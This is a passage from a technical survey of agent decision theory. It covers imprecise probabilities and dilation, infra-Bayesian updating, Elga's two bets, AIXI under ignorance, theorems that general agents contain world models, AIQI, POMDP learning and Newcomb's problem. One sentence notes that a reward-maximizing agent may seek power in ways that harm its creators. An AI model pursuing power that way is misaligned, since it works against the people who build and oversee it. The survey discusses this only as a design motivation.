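The agent's belief about the fair coin has moved from 0.5 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. If the witness had reported that the coins differed, the probability would have been 1 − q, which covers the same interval. The agent therefore knows beforehand that either report will leave it completely undecided about a coin it knows to be fair, which is an extreme case of dilation.

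Dilation can make free information harmful. Suppose the agent can pay 40 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the fair coin landed heads. Before the report, the bet has an expected profit of 10 cents. After either report, its lower expectation is a loss of 40 cents, so an agent that maximizes the lower expectation declines it. The agent would therefore pay up to 10 cents to avoid hearing the report before it decides. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) points out that this conflicts with Ramsey and I. J. Good's Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

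Dilation also weakens the argument that credal sets are useful because they represent the weight of evidence. Walley tentatively measured that weight by the gap between the upper and lower probabilities, with a narrower gap meaning more evidence, but in dilation the gap widens as the agent gets more evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the argument needs more care.

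However, the dilated belief is easy to defend. Once the agent knows that the coins match, "the fair coin landed heads" and "the unknown coin landed heads" are either both true or both false, so it should believe them equally. It could do this by moving its belief about the unknown coin to 0.5, but the report gives no reason to do so, because a match is equally likely whatever that coin's bias. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, add that similar losses of opinion occur under a much broader class of theories, so dilation is not just an artefact of using sets. These replies justify the agent's belief after the report, but they don't justify paying to avoid the report.

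### Evidence that changes nothing

An agent can fail to learn because its set of priors is too large. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin and so includes every prior over its bias. One of these priors is equivalent to having already seen the coin land tails a million times. After 100 heads in a row, it still gives heads a probability of only about 0.0001 on the next toss. However many tosses the agent sees, some priors in the set barely change, so its probabilities for heads still range from 0 to 1. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder describes this inertia as a known problem for the view that the set should include every credence function compatible with the evidence.

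The agent can learn if it limits how much weight its priors carry relative to the data. Suppose each prior counts as two imaginary tosses, divided between heads and tails in any proportion. After s heads in n tosses, the probability of heads then ranges from s/(n + 2) to (s + 2)/(n + 2), and Laplace's rule of succession gives the midpoint. The range is 0 to 1 before any tosses, 0.83 to 1 after ten heads in a row, and 0.98 to 1 after a hundred.

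Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not an issue for a large class of imprecise beliefs. But before the first toss, the agent has no evidence that favours two imaginary tosses over twenty or two hundred. The limit on imaginary tosses is therefore an inductive assumption, like a Bayesian's prior, which is awkward for anyone who adopted credal sets to assume nothing beyond the evidence.

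### Plans that the agent abandons

Learning can also lead an agent to reject its own plan, as it did in the naming game with Copy and Reverse Heads. Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, gives another example. A maxmin agent prefers the $100 bet on "black or yellow" to the one on "red or yellow", because the first bet's lower expectation is $67 and the second's is $33.

Now suppose the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow and may then change its bet. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black between 0 and 2/3. The lower expectation is then $33 for "red or yellow" and $0 for "black or yellow", so the agent switches to "red or yellow".

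But choosing "black or yellow" and switching whenever the ball is not yellow has the same results as choosing "red or yellow" from the start. The agent ends up with the bet it liked less, and its guarantee falls from $67 to $33. It can foresee this but cannot prevent it unless it can commit to its plan in advance or update differently. An agent is dynamically consistent if its later preferences never overturn its plans in this way.

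Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, worked out when a maxmin agent is dynamically consistent. They assume that after every sequence of observations, the agent's preferences satisfy adapted versions of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, and the agent ignores what it would have received in branches it now knows to be impossible. Such an agent is dynamically consistent exactly when it conditions each distribution separately and its credal set is rectangular. A rectangular set contains every distribution made by combining one member's probabilities for the next observation with other members' probabilities for what comes after it.

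The set of distributions for the urn is not rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is yellow. One distribution in the set has no yellow balls. Another has no black balls, so red is certain once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow. Combining the first distribution's probability of yellow with the second's probability of red given "not yellow" describes an urn in which every ball is red, and the agent knows that the urn is not like that.

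Every credal set has a smallest rectangular set containing it, and the agent could adopt that set instead. For the urn, the probability of red would range from 1/9 to 1. The lower expectation of "black or yellow" would fall to $0, so the agent would choose "red or yellow" at the start and never switch. In the two-coin problem, the same enlargement would let the fair coin's probability of heads range from 0 to 1 before any report. The agent would no longer pay to avoid information, but only because it had discarded its knowledge that the coin is fair.

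Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn. The original set for the urn is rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is red, because red has probability 1/3 in every distribution and the remaining 2/3 can be split between black and yellow in any way. Epstein and Schneider fix in advance the order in which information arrives, and acknowledge that dynamic consistency may be limiting. Fixing the order is a serious restriction for an agent in an unfamiliar environment, which may not know what it will observe next.

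The infra-Bayesian update instead keeps counting payoffs from outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent still counts the $100 it would have won on a yellow ball, weighted by the probability that each distribution gave to yellow. Keeping the bet on "black or yellow" is then worth $67 under every distribution, while switching is worth $33 if there are no yellow balls.

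| Way of updating | Bet before learning anything | Bet if the ball is not yellow | Guaranteed expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition each distribution | Black or yellow | Switches to "red or yellow" | $33 |
| Adopt the rectangular set, then condition | Red or yellow | Keeps it | $33 |
| Infra-Bayesian update | Black or yellow | Keeps it | $67 |

The update also removes the harm in the two-coin problem. Suppose the agent plans to buy the 40-cent bet whatever the witness reports. The case where the coins match adds 0.5(q − 0.4) dollars to the plan's value, and the case where they differ adds 0.5(0.6 − q) dollars. The total is 10 cents for any value of q, so the agent still buys the bet and has no reason to avoid the report.

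### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent always has precise probabilities. In his example, an agent that cares only about money knows it will be offered two bets on rain, one immediately after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Together the bets gain $5 whether or not it rains, so Elga maintains that a rational agent will accept at least one. An agent with a single probability p for rain will always do so, because A has a positive expected payoff when p is below 0.6 and B has one when p is above 0.4.

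Suppose the agent's probability for rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A's expected value then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. If the agent judges each bet separately by its lower expectation, it rejects both and misses the $5 that taking both would guarantee. E-admissibility and maximality make each bet optional, so they also permit the agent to reject both.

Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. One is for the agent to bet according to the midpoint of its range, 0.45, and value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. But evidence too vague to justify an exact probability also seems too vague to justify an exact price.

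The agent could also narrow its beliefs to fit its actions. After rejecting A, it would keep only the probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, which would make B attractive. But an agent that followed this rule would become more confident of rain by choosing to wear a poncho, even though that choice is not evidence of rain.

Another repair is for an agent that rejects A to plan to accept B and then follow that plan. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. If she has rejected A, the plan requires her to accept B, but if nobody had offered her A, she could have turned B down. Since her beliefs and the payoffs from B are the same in both cases, Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept B in only one of them.

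In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Comparing complete plans supports their conclusion.

| Plan | Expected payoff at p = 0.1 | Expected payoff at p = 0.8 | Values of p for which the plan is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | $5 | $5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
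| Accept only A | $12.50 | −$5 | Below 0.4 |
| Accept only B | −$7.50 | $10 | Above 0.6 |
| Reject both | $0 | $0 | None |

All three decision rules now exclude rejecting both bets, and maximizing the lower expectation selects accepting both. A maxmin agent doesn't have to commit to this plan in advance. Once it holds A, adding B raises its lower expectation from −$5 to $5, so it will accept B. If it rejects A, it will also reject B and get nothing. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore accepts A and then B. Elga's example is a problem for the maxmin rule only if the agent ignores bets it already holds or bets still to come.

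The example is harder for an agent that uses E-admissibility, because after rejecting A it may still reject B. To avoid rejecting both, it has to stick to its plan, and Elga is right that Sally's choice would then depend on an offer she can no longer accept. But the infra-Bayesian update already makes present choices depend on what can no longer happen, and the agent gets a better guarantee in return. So Elga's argument is convincing against making imprecise choices one at a time, but not against having imprecise beliefs.

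### Tests on slot machines

There is little experimental evidence on whether imprecise beliefs help a working agent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a workshop paper, reports two relevant tests. In one, the probability that a slot machine pays can change on every pull, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, whose probability of paying is at least 0.4, however well the first one does. This inertia is deliberate, because past results don't help predict the next pull.

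The infra-Bayesian agent's regret in this test is at most 0.3 per pull, compared with 0.5 for a Bayesian whose prior favours the other machine. But according to the paper, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted values would make the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent.

In the other test, one machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the machine that pays more often also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 on each pull. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent instead takes the worst case over safe and risky worlds, though it has an ordinary prior over which machine pays more often. Some of the Bayesian agents use Thompson sampling, and the others are greedy, always choosing the machine with the higher expected reward.

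| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampler | 99% | 28.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampler | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 0% |
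| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampler | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesians with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right one. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to nearly 100 times as much regret as the greedy Bayesian had.

The figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of disaster on each pull of the trapped machine. If those were the settings, each such pull lowers the reward by 9.6 on average, and each failure to play the better machine in a safe world lowers it by 0.4. A Bayesian that knows which machine pays more often should avoid that machine if it assigns a probability above 4% to a risky world. The unsuccessful Bayesians started with a probability of 1%, and a greedy Bayesian that started at 10% would probably have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian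 agent.

The test therefore shows the danger of a badly overconfident prior, but gives no reason to prefer a set of distributions to a more cautious prior. The researchers also did not test a Bayesian agent with a wrong prior in mostly safe worlds. If it had expected traps almost everywhere, it would probably have lost about as much as the infra-Bayesian agent. Because the machines keep no state between pulls, the results provide little evidence about whether an agent can keep to a plan of several steps.

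### Death or ignorance in AIXI

AIXI's beliefs can also be imprecise if the probability missing from its prior represents ignorance rather than a chance of death, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* suggests. In the paper's example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, and a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). Switching between the two interpretations reverses the ranking of the safe and risky policies.

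An agent that always takes the risky action receives exactly k rewards with probability 2^(−(k+1)), and these are worth 2(1 − 2^(−k)) in total. If the end of the interaction means death, the agent receives nothing more, and the policy's value is

Σₖ 2^(−(k+1)) · 2(1 − 2^(−k)) = 2/3

where k runs from zero upwards. If the end means ignorance, the Choquet integral adds the worst possible continuation. The lowest reward is 1 and the remaining steps have a total weight of 2^(−k), so the value is

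Σₖ 2^(−(k+1)) · [ 2(1 − 2^(−k)) + 2^(−k) ] = 4/3

Always taking the safe action has value 1 under both interpretations, so only an agent that expects that it may die chooses this policy. The risky policy would have value 2 if an ignorant agent assumed the best continuation instead of the worst, or used Solomonoff's normalization.

The death interpretation also makes the agent's choice depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. Subtracting 1 from both rewards makes the safe policy worth 0 and the risky policy worth 1/3, so the agent now prefers the risky policy. Under the ignorance interpretation, both values fall by 1, so the preference stays the same.

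With negative rewards, the death interpretation can make an agent suicidal, a problem that Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter studied in 2016. Suppose the safe action gives −1 per step and the risky action −2. If the end is treated as death, the safe policy is worth −1 and the risky policy −2/3, so the agent prefers the risky action despite its lower reward, because it is likely to end the interaction sooner. On the ignorance interpretation, the risky policy is worth −2, so the agent chooses the safe action.

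The right interpretation depends on what a program represents. If it literally describes the world, the agent may die when the program stops producing output. If it is only a forecasting method, the agent has just run out of forecasts from that program. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* finds no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death, so ignorance seems the better interpretation.

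### Goals other than reward

The same paper generalizes AIXI by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each complete history. The environment then only has to provide observations. One reason for the change is that an agent that maximizes a reward signal may seek power in ways that harm its creators, so a designer may want to specify the goal directly. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which value information instead of reward, are a special case.

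Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose the agent can press a button once and receives a utility of 1 − 1/t for pressing it at step t. Pressing at step 2 gives 0.5 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, but never pressing gives 0. Whatever step the agent chooses, the next one would be better. The paper rules out such cases by requiring the utility function u to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of any history determines its utility to any desired precision. Discounted rewards meet this condition, and every continuous u has an optimal policy.

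Under the death interpretation, the designer must also assign a utility to every history that might end early, whereas under the ignorance interpretation the worst continuation determines that utility.

Treating missing probability as ignorance can also make values easier to approximate. If a program can approximate both u and the probabilities of histories from below, it can do the same for the Choquet value of a policy. Its estimate starts from the worst case for whatever it has not yet computed, so finding more possible histories can only raise the estimate. If missing probability is treated as death instead, and rewards can be negative, finding that a history continues may lower the estimate. When the lowest possible reward is zero, the two interpretations give the same value, so AIXI's usual value function can also be approximated from below.

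AIXI's actions are still incomputable, because the choice between two actions depends on how much further each estimate will rise. Leike and Hutter's method for finding nearly optimal policies in the limit did not need this property, although it may help prove that AIXItl converges.

Unlike the agent in Ellsberg's urn example, an AIXI that treats missing probability as ignorance keeps to its plans. Its Choquet value equals an ordinary expected utility in which each history that ends early has the utility of its worst continuation. A policy that is optimal at the start therefore remains optimal, except perhaps after histories of probability zero. This works because the agent assigns a precise probability to each point at which its hypotheses might stop making predictions, and leaves open only what happens afterwards.

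## Whether an agent needs a model of its environment, and whether it can learn one

AIXI and infra-Bayesian learners choose actions by considering hypotheses about the environment. Much of practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning that the agent learns which actions lead to reward without predicting what it will observe. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that agents could behave intelligently without internal representations, because they can sense the world directly instead of consulting a model of it. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its world works.

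### Reading probabilities from choices

The theorem applies to a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. Its policy is deterministic and depends on both the goal and the history. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "clean the kitchen, then return to the charger", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

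Suppose a robot in the four-cell corridor can see which cell it is in. When it tries to move east from cell 2, it reaches cell 3 with probability 0.9. To discover this number, an observer gives the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Start by moving west, then try the move from cell 2 ten times and reach cell 3 at most k times.
- Start by moving east, then try the move from cell 2 ten times and reach cell 3 more than k times.

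The robot's first move commits it to one of these bets.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | East |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | East |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | West |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | West |

The observer raises k from 0 to 10 and finds that the robot's first move changes at k = 9. Nine is therefore the median number of successes in ten attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.9. The observer only needs to know the first move the robot would choose for each goal. Even a robot with a failure rate of 0.4 must switch at the same point, because 0.35 is less than 60% of 0.65.

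Let p be the true probability, p̂ the estimate and n the number of attempts. Then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) )

These goals have a depth of 2n + 1. With 100 attempts and a failure rate of 0.2, the error in the robot's case is at most 0.034. With 10,000 attempts, it is at most 0.03 even if the robot succeeds only 1% as often as the best policy. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state, the observer recovers the whole transition function, except for rare transitions. If a transition has probability 0.001, the error bound after 100 attempts is 0.003 even for a perfect agent, so the agent need not know that the transition can happen.

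An agent whose goals concern only the next step must know which action is most likely to succeed, but it doesn't need to know how likely. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy gives no useful information about the size of any transition probability.

They also tested the procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the recovered probabilities. The average error in these probabilities still fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem's requirement of competence at every goal therefore seems stronger than necessary, at least in small worlds.

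Savage's theorem also attributes probabilities to an agent based on its choices, but those probabilities may be wrong. This procedure recovers the true ones because it assumes that the agent succeeds. It shows that the agent's policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot see the state. The observer now looks for the value of k at which the agent starts to favour the other bet. The estimate satisfies

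|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, with L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For the corridor robot with 100 attempts and a failure rate of 0.2, the bound rises from 0.034 to 0.059. The error still shrinks like 1/√n, but δ must now be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets always succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, yet its choices give no information about the environment.

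Hidden states do not change the bound, because an agent can pursue these goals without knowing which state it is in. It needs knowledge only for its first choice. After that, it can act at random, and with probability one it will eventually try the right action in the right state n times.

For example, suppose an agent in the tiger problem is deaf and never finds out what is behind the doors it opens. One bet is that, of the first 100 times the agent opens the left-hand door with the tiger behind it, at most k will be followed by the tiger being on the left again. The agent can open doors at random until it has done this 100 times, although it never knows when it has. To choose well between this bet and its opposite, it has to know that the tiger returns to the left half the time.

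The procedure therefore recovers the transition probabilities between hidden states, but not the observation function, since the best policies for these goals can ignore observations. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends on goals defined in terms of hidden states. If every state looks the same and the goals are defined only in terms of observations, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from it. A penalty for delay might also invalidate the result, because acting at random would no longer be optimal.

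The deaf agent could not have learned from experience how often the tiger returns to the left. The theorem is therefore best understood as a limit on agents that start without this knowledge. They can't become reliably good at such goals unless someone gives them the probabilities.

Cifuentes also found a more efficient set of goals for deterministic agents in fully observed worlds. Each goal offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. The corridor robot should prefer to bet on 21 successes in a row (probability 0.109) rather than one failure (0.1), but on one failure rather than 22 successes in a row (0.098). These two choices show that p lies between about 0.897 and 0.901. In general, the error shrinks like (log n)/n.

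*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces competence at every goal with low average regret over the bets. Regret is the proportion by which the agent falls short of the best chance of success. The policy may again be random, but the states are visible. The bound on the average error in the recovered probabilities never falls below the average regret, however deep the goals are. This is reasonable because an agent can do well on average while knowing nothing about a few transitions.

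### An agent that predicts only its own reward

Kim and Lee designed a model-free counterpart to AIXI called AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction. (Q is the usual symbol for the value of an action.) AIQI's hypotheses are return-predictors, which give probabilities for the agent's own future reward instead of its percepts. At each step, it does the following:

1. For each available action, it uses a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors to predict its total discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels.
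2. It takes the action with the highest expected total. With a small probability τ, it picks an action at random instead.
3. It records the percept. Once it has seen all H rewards that follow an action, it can calculate the actual total and use it to update the mixture.

Because of the delay in the last step, the agent can't add a total to its history at every step. If H is 3, for example, then at step 11 it does not yet know the totals for steps 9 and 10. AIQI solves this by keeping N separate mixtures, where N is at least H, and giving each one a total only every N steps. With N = 5, the mixture it uses at step 11 has already received the totals for steps 1 and 6.

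AIQI never simulates the environment or plans ahead. When it makes predictions, it assumes that it will keep behaving as it does now, so it improves its policy one action at a time. This is enough because if some longer plan is better than its current behaviour, changing a single action at some point along that plan must be an improvement. AIQI's random actions occasionally take it through the start of every short plan, so it learns to predict what follows and then makes that change.

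Kim and Lee proved that, for any ε > 0 and suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the best attainable value, with probability one. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the settings in their proof are H = 917, N = 1,307 and M = 10,000, with a random action about once every 10,000 steps. The proof also requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the hypotheses must include the true distribution of AIQI's own returns, which depends on how AIQI will behave. A hypothesis class built with a reflective oracle meets this condition.

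Unlike AIXI, AIQI can undervalue an action when it learns from data that another policy produced. Suppose opening a door leads to a prize only if the agent then turns a handle, and the other policy turns the handle one time in a hundred. AIQI learns to value opening the door as if it would also turn the handle that rarely. An agent with a model of the environment can work out what would happen if it always turned the handle. Kim and Lee proved that in some problems of this kind AIQI stays below the best value, although another policy reaches it.

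### Two meanings of "model"

Kim and Lee conclude that an agent can be asymptotically optimal without an explicit world model. This seems to contradict Richens and colleagues because the two papers use "world model" differently. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers apply the term to everything from learned simulators to the knowledge implicit in a policy. AIQI has no component that predicts percepts, so it has no model in Kim and Lee's sense. Richens and colleagues count as a model any approximation of the transition function that someone could extract from the agent's policy, and an agent without an explicit model may still contain one.

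Richens and colleagues also require the agent to be competent at many goals, whereas AIQI maximizes a single reward signal. In the tiger problem, for instance, waiting for a lead of two growls is the best long-run policy when the agent hears correctly 85% of the time, and it would still be the best if the agent's hearing were slightly better or worse. An observer could not recover the 85% figure from that policy. An agent with one goal can therefore be optimal without containing an accurate model in either sense.

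In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) connect the values of actions to a model of the environment. Consider a goal that gives a reward of 1 if the next state is s′ and 0 otherwise. The value of an action for this goal equals the probability that the action leads to s′. If an agent's memory contains enough information to predict the value of every action for every goal of this kind, the transition probabilities can be decoded from that memory. Yamin and colleagues assume that the agent can make these predictions, rather than deriving this from its success at other tasks.

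The results are therefore compatible. If AIQI's observations showed which of many such goals currently determined its reward, one could also work out the transition probabilities from accurate predictions of its returns. The distinction between predicting reward and modelling the world matters most for an agent with few goals.

### What the agent has to remember

An agent can calculate a belief state only if it knows the possible hidden states and the rules that govern them. A predictive state representation, which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced in 2001, replaces hidden states with predictions about tests. A test is a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as "listen, and hear a growl on the left". The agent stores the probabilities of a few core tests and uses them to calculate the probability of any other test.

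While the agent is only listening in the tiger problem, one core test is enough. Let q be the probability that the next growl comes from the left. After a growl on the left, the new value is

q′ = 0.15 + 0.85 (q − 0.15) / q

Starting from 0.5, one growl on the left raises q to 0.745 and a second raises it to 0.829. The belief state would give the same predictions, but the formula has no term for the tiger. A world with k hidden states never needs more than k core tests, and some predictive state representations with finitely many tests describe worlds that no finite-state POMDP can match. Predictive state representations also have an advantage for learning, because an agent can check its predictions against what it observes but may never see a hidden state.

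These theories show that belief states and predictive states are sufficient for acting well. Nayebi uses bets on the results of tests to study what an agent must remember. Suppose the agent has heard one growl and must bet on which side the next will come from. If it remembers the first growl, it can win with probability 0.745. If its memory is the same after a growl on either side, it must bet the same way in both cases and wins half the time on average, about a third less often than the best possible. In general, low average regret requires an agent's memory to separate histories that lead to clearly different predictions, provided that the bets test the difference. Its memory need not separate hidden states that no test can distinguish, so this approach avoids the oddity of the deaf agent.

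Yamin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for an agent that can see the state but not which of several worlds it is in. Suppose a robot's controls are reversed in some buildings, so the command "east" moves it west. Every good route passes through a certain junction, where the robot needs opposite commands in the two kinds of building, and choosing the wrong one lowers its total reward by 0.5, ignoring discounting. If the robot's total reward is within 0.05 of the best possible in both kinds, then someone who could see only its memory at the junction could tell which kind of building it was in at least 90% of the time. The result holds however the robot learns, with or without Bayes' rule.

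### Planning with a known model

Choosing an action can be hard even with a correct model. If the agent can see the state, a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that deciding whether an agent can reach a given expected reward in a POMDP, where the state is hidden, is PSPACE-complete, even if the number of steps is no larger than the number of states. The problem is therefore at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including every problem in NP. If the agent observes nothing, a plan is a list of actions, but finding the best list is still NP-hard.

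Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always determine whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability. The same is true of whether some policy's discounted reward exceeds a given threshold. With discounting, however, a program can calculate the best value as closely as required by ignoring the distant future, so it may fail to give an answer only when that value exactly equals the threshold. Without discounting, even approximation is undecidable in general.

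These are worst-case results, and many particular POMDPs are manageable. MC-AIXI, for example, matched optimal play in the tiger problem.

### Learning a hidden world

Some POMDPs are easy to plan in but very hard to learn. Consider a combination lock with 4 buttons and a code 10 presses long. The lock needs only two hidden states at each step, "right so far" and "already wrong", and anyone who knows the code can open it at once. But an agent that doesn't know the code has to try the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible codes one by one, because the lock gives no feedback until the last press, like the secret sequence of 20 actions in the example about regret. Avoiding an explicit model doesn't help, because an agent that predicts only its reward has no evidence that favours any button until the lock first opens.

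Now suppose a light shows after every press whether the sequence is right so far. The agent can find the code one press at a time. It makes at most three mistakes at each position, so it opens the lock by the 31st attempt. The hidden states and the code are the same as before, but the agent can now tell the state from its observations.

Qinghua Liu and colleagues turned this difference into a general condition in 2022. Let O be the matrix that converts a belief b over hidden states into probabilities for the next observation. A POMDP is weakly revealing if there is a number α > 0 such that, for any two beliefs b and b′,

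‖Ob − Ob′‖ ≥ α ‖b − b′‖

where the bars denote the length of a vector. Different beliefs must therefore lead to noticeably different observations. (Strictly, the condition requires α to be no larger than the smallest singular value of O.) When the agent listens in the tiger problem, α is 0.7 with 85% hearing, 0.3 with 65% hearing and 0 if it hears only noise. For the lock without a light, α is 0. With a light that is right 85% of the time, it is 0.7.

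Liu and colleagues proved that an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy for a weakly revealing POMDP in a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and observations, the length of an episode and 1/α. Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. It then picks the model with the highest predicted reward and follows the best policy for that model. If the policy earns less than predicted, the new data are evidence against the model. For worlds with more hidden states than observations, a version of the weakly revealing condition uses several observations in a row.

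The guarantee limits how much experience the agent needs, but not how much computation, since searching through all the plausible models may take exponential time. Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi reduced the computing time, also in 2022, under a closely related condition. When observations are informative enough, old evidence gradually stops affecting the belief state, so the agent can plan from a short window of recent actions and observations. The computing time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

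*Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* proves that regret must in general grow exponentially with episode length, but that a form of Thompson sampling has only polynomial regret in weakly revealing POMDPs. Fan Chen, Yu Bai and Song Mei extended efficient learning to a wider class that includes many predictive state representations.

The weakly revealing condition is strict because it excludes any world where an important fact has no observable effect until much later. Describing the world by tests instead of hidden states does not remove this difficulty. On the lock without a light, the only test that distinguishes a correct first press from a wrong one is to enter the rest of the code, which the agent does not know.

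## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

A combination lock responds to the buttons an agent presses, regardless of how the agent chose them. The standard framework treats every environment this way, so the probability of the next percept, ν(e | h, a), does not depend on the policy. According to *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020), this means nothing outside AIXI can make its reward depend on how likely it was to choose an action.

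The assumption fails when something can predict the agent. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car. Suppose its maker tests a careful and an aggressive driving style, picking one at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and the careful style may do better. But once everyone knows that these cars always drive carefully, some drivers will cut in front of them, and careful driving will be slower and less safe than the test suggested. A model of this has to let the percept depend on the policy π as well: ν(e | h, a, π).

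### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing 1. A predictor has already put 10 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box ("one-boxing"), and has left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both ("two-boxing").

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
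|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 11 | 1 |

Let α be the probability that the prediction is correct. An agent that takes one box can expect 10α, and an agent that takes both can expect

11(1 − α) + α = 11 − 10α

One-boxing and two-boxing have equal expected value when the predictor's accuracy is α = 0.55. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing is worth 9 and two-boxing is worth 2.

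This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which treats the action as evidence about what the box contains. Causal decision theory considers only what the action can cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. The agent's choice cannot change the box's contents, so if the box is full with probability f, one-boxing is worth 10f and two-boxing is worth 10f + 1. A causal agent therefore takes both boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

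In general, let s be a hidden state, such as the contents of the box, and R(s, a) the reward for action a in that state. The two theories value the action as follows:

Evidential: Σₛ P(s | a) R(s, a)

Causal: Σₛ P(s) R(s, a)

The causal formula treats the action as an intervention, which Judea Pearl writes as do(a). An intervention sets the action independently of whatever would normally influence it, so the action provides no evidence about the hidden state.

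Evidential reasoning does badly in another problem, from Everitt, Leike and Hutter's *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015). Half of all people have a parasite that lowers their utility by 10 and makes them fond of cats. When they meet a kitten, 80% of infected people pet it, but only 20% of healthy people do. Petting adds 1 to utility and doesn't cause infection. An evidential agent treats petting as a sign of infection, so it values petting at −7 and not petting at −2. A causal agent values them at −4 and −5, so it pets the kitten and is better off by 1 whether or not it has the parasite.

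One defence of evidential decision theory is that an agent can notice its fondness for the kitten before it acts, so petting the kitten gives it no new evidence. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that this defence can work if the agent deliberates in the right way, and that evidential agents would then make the same choices as causal ones.

### Three rules for a sequence of actions

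Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to agents that act repeatedly in a world with a hidden state. Their agent has a model μ that covers its own actions as well as its percepts. It can predict the next percept in three ways:

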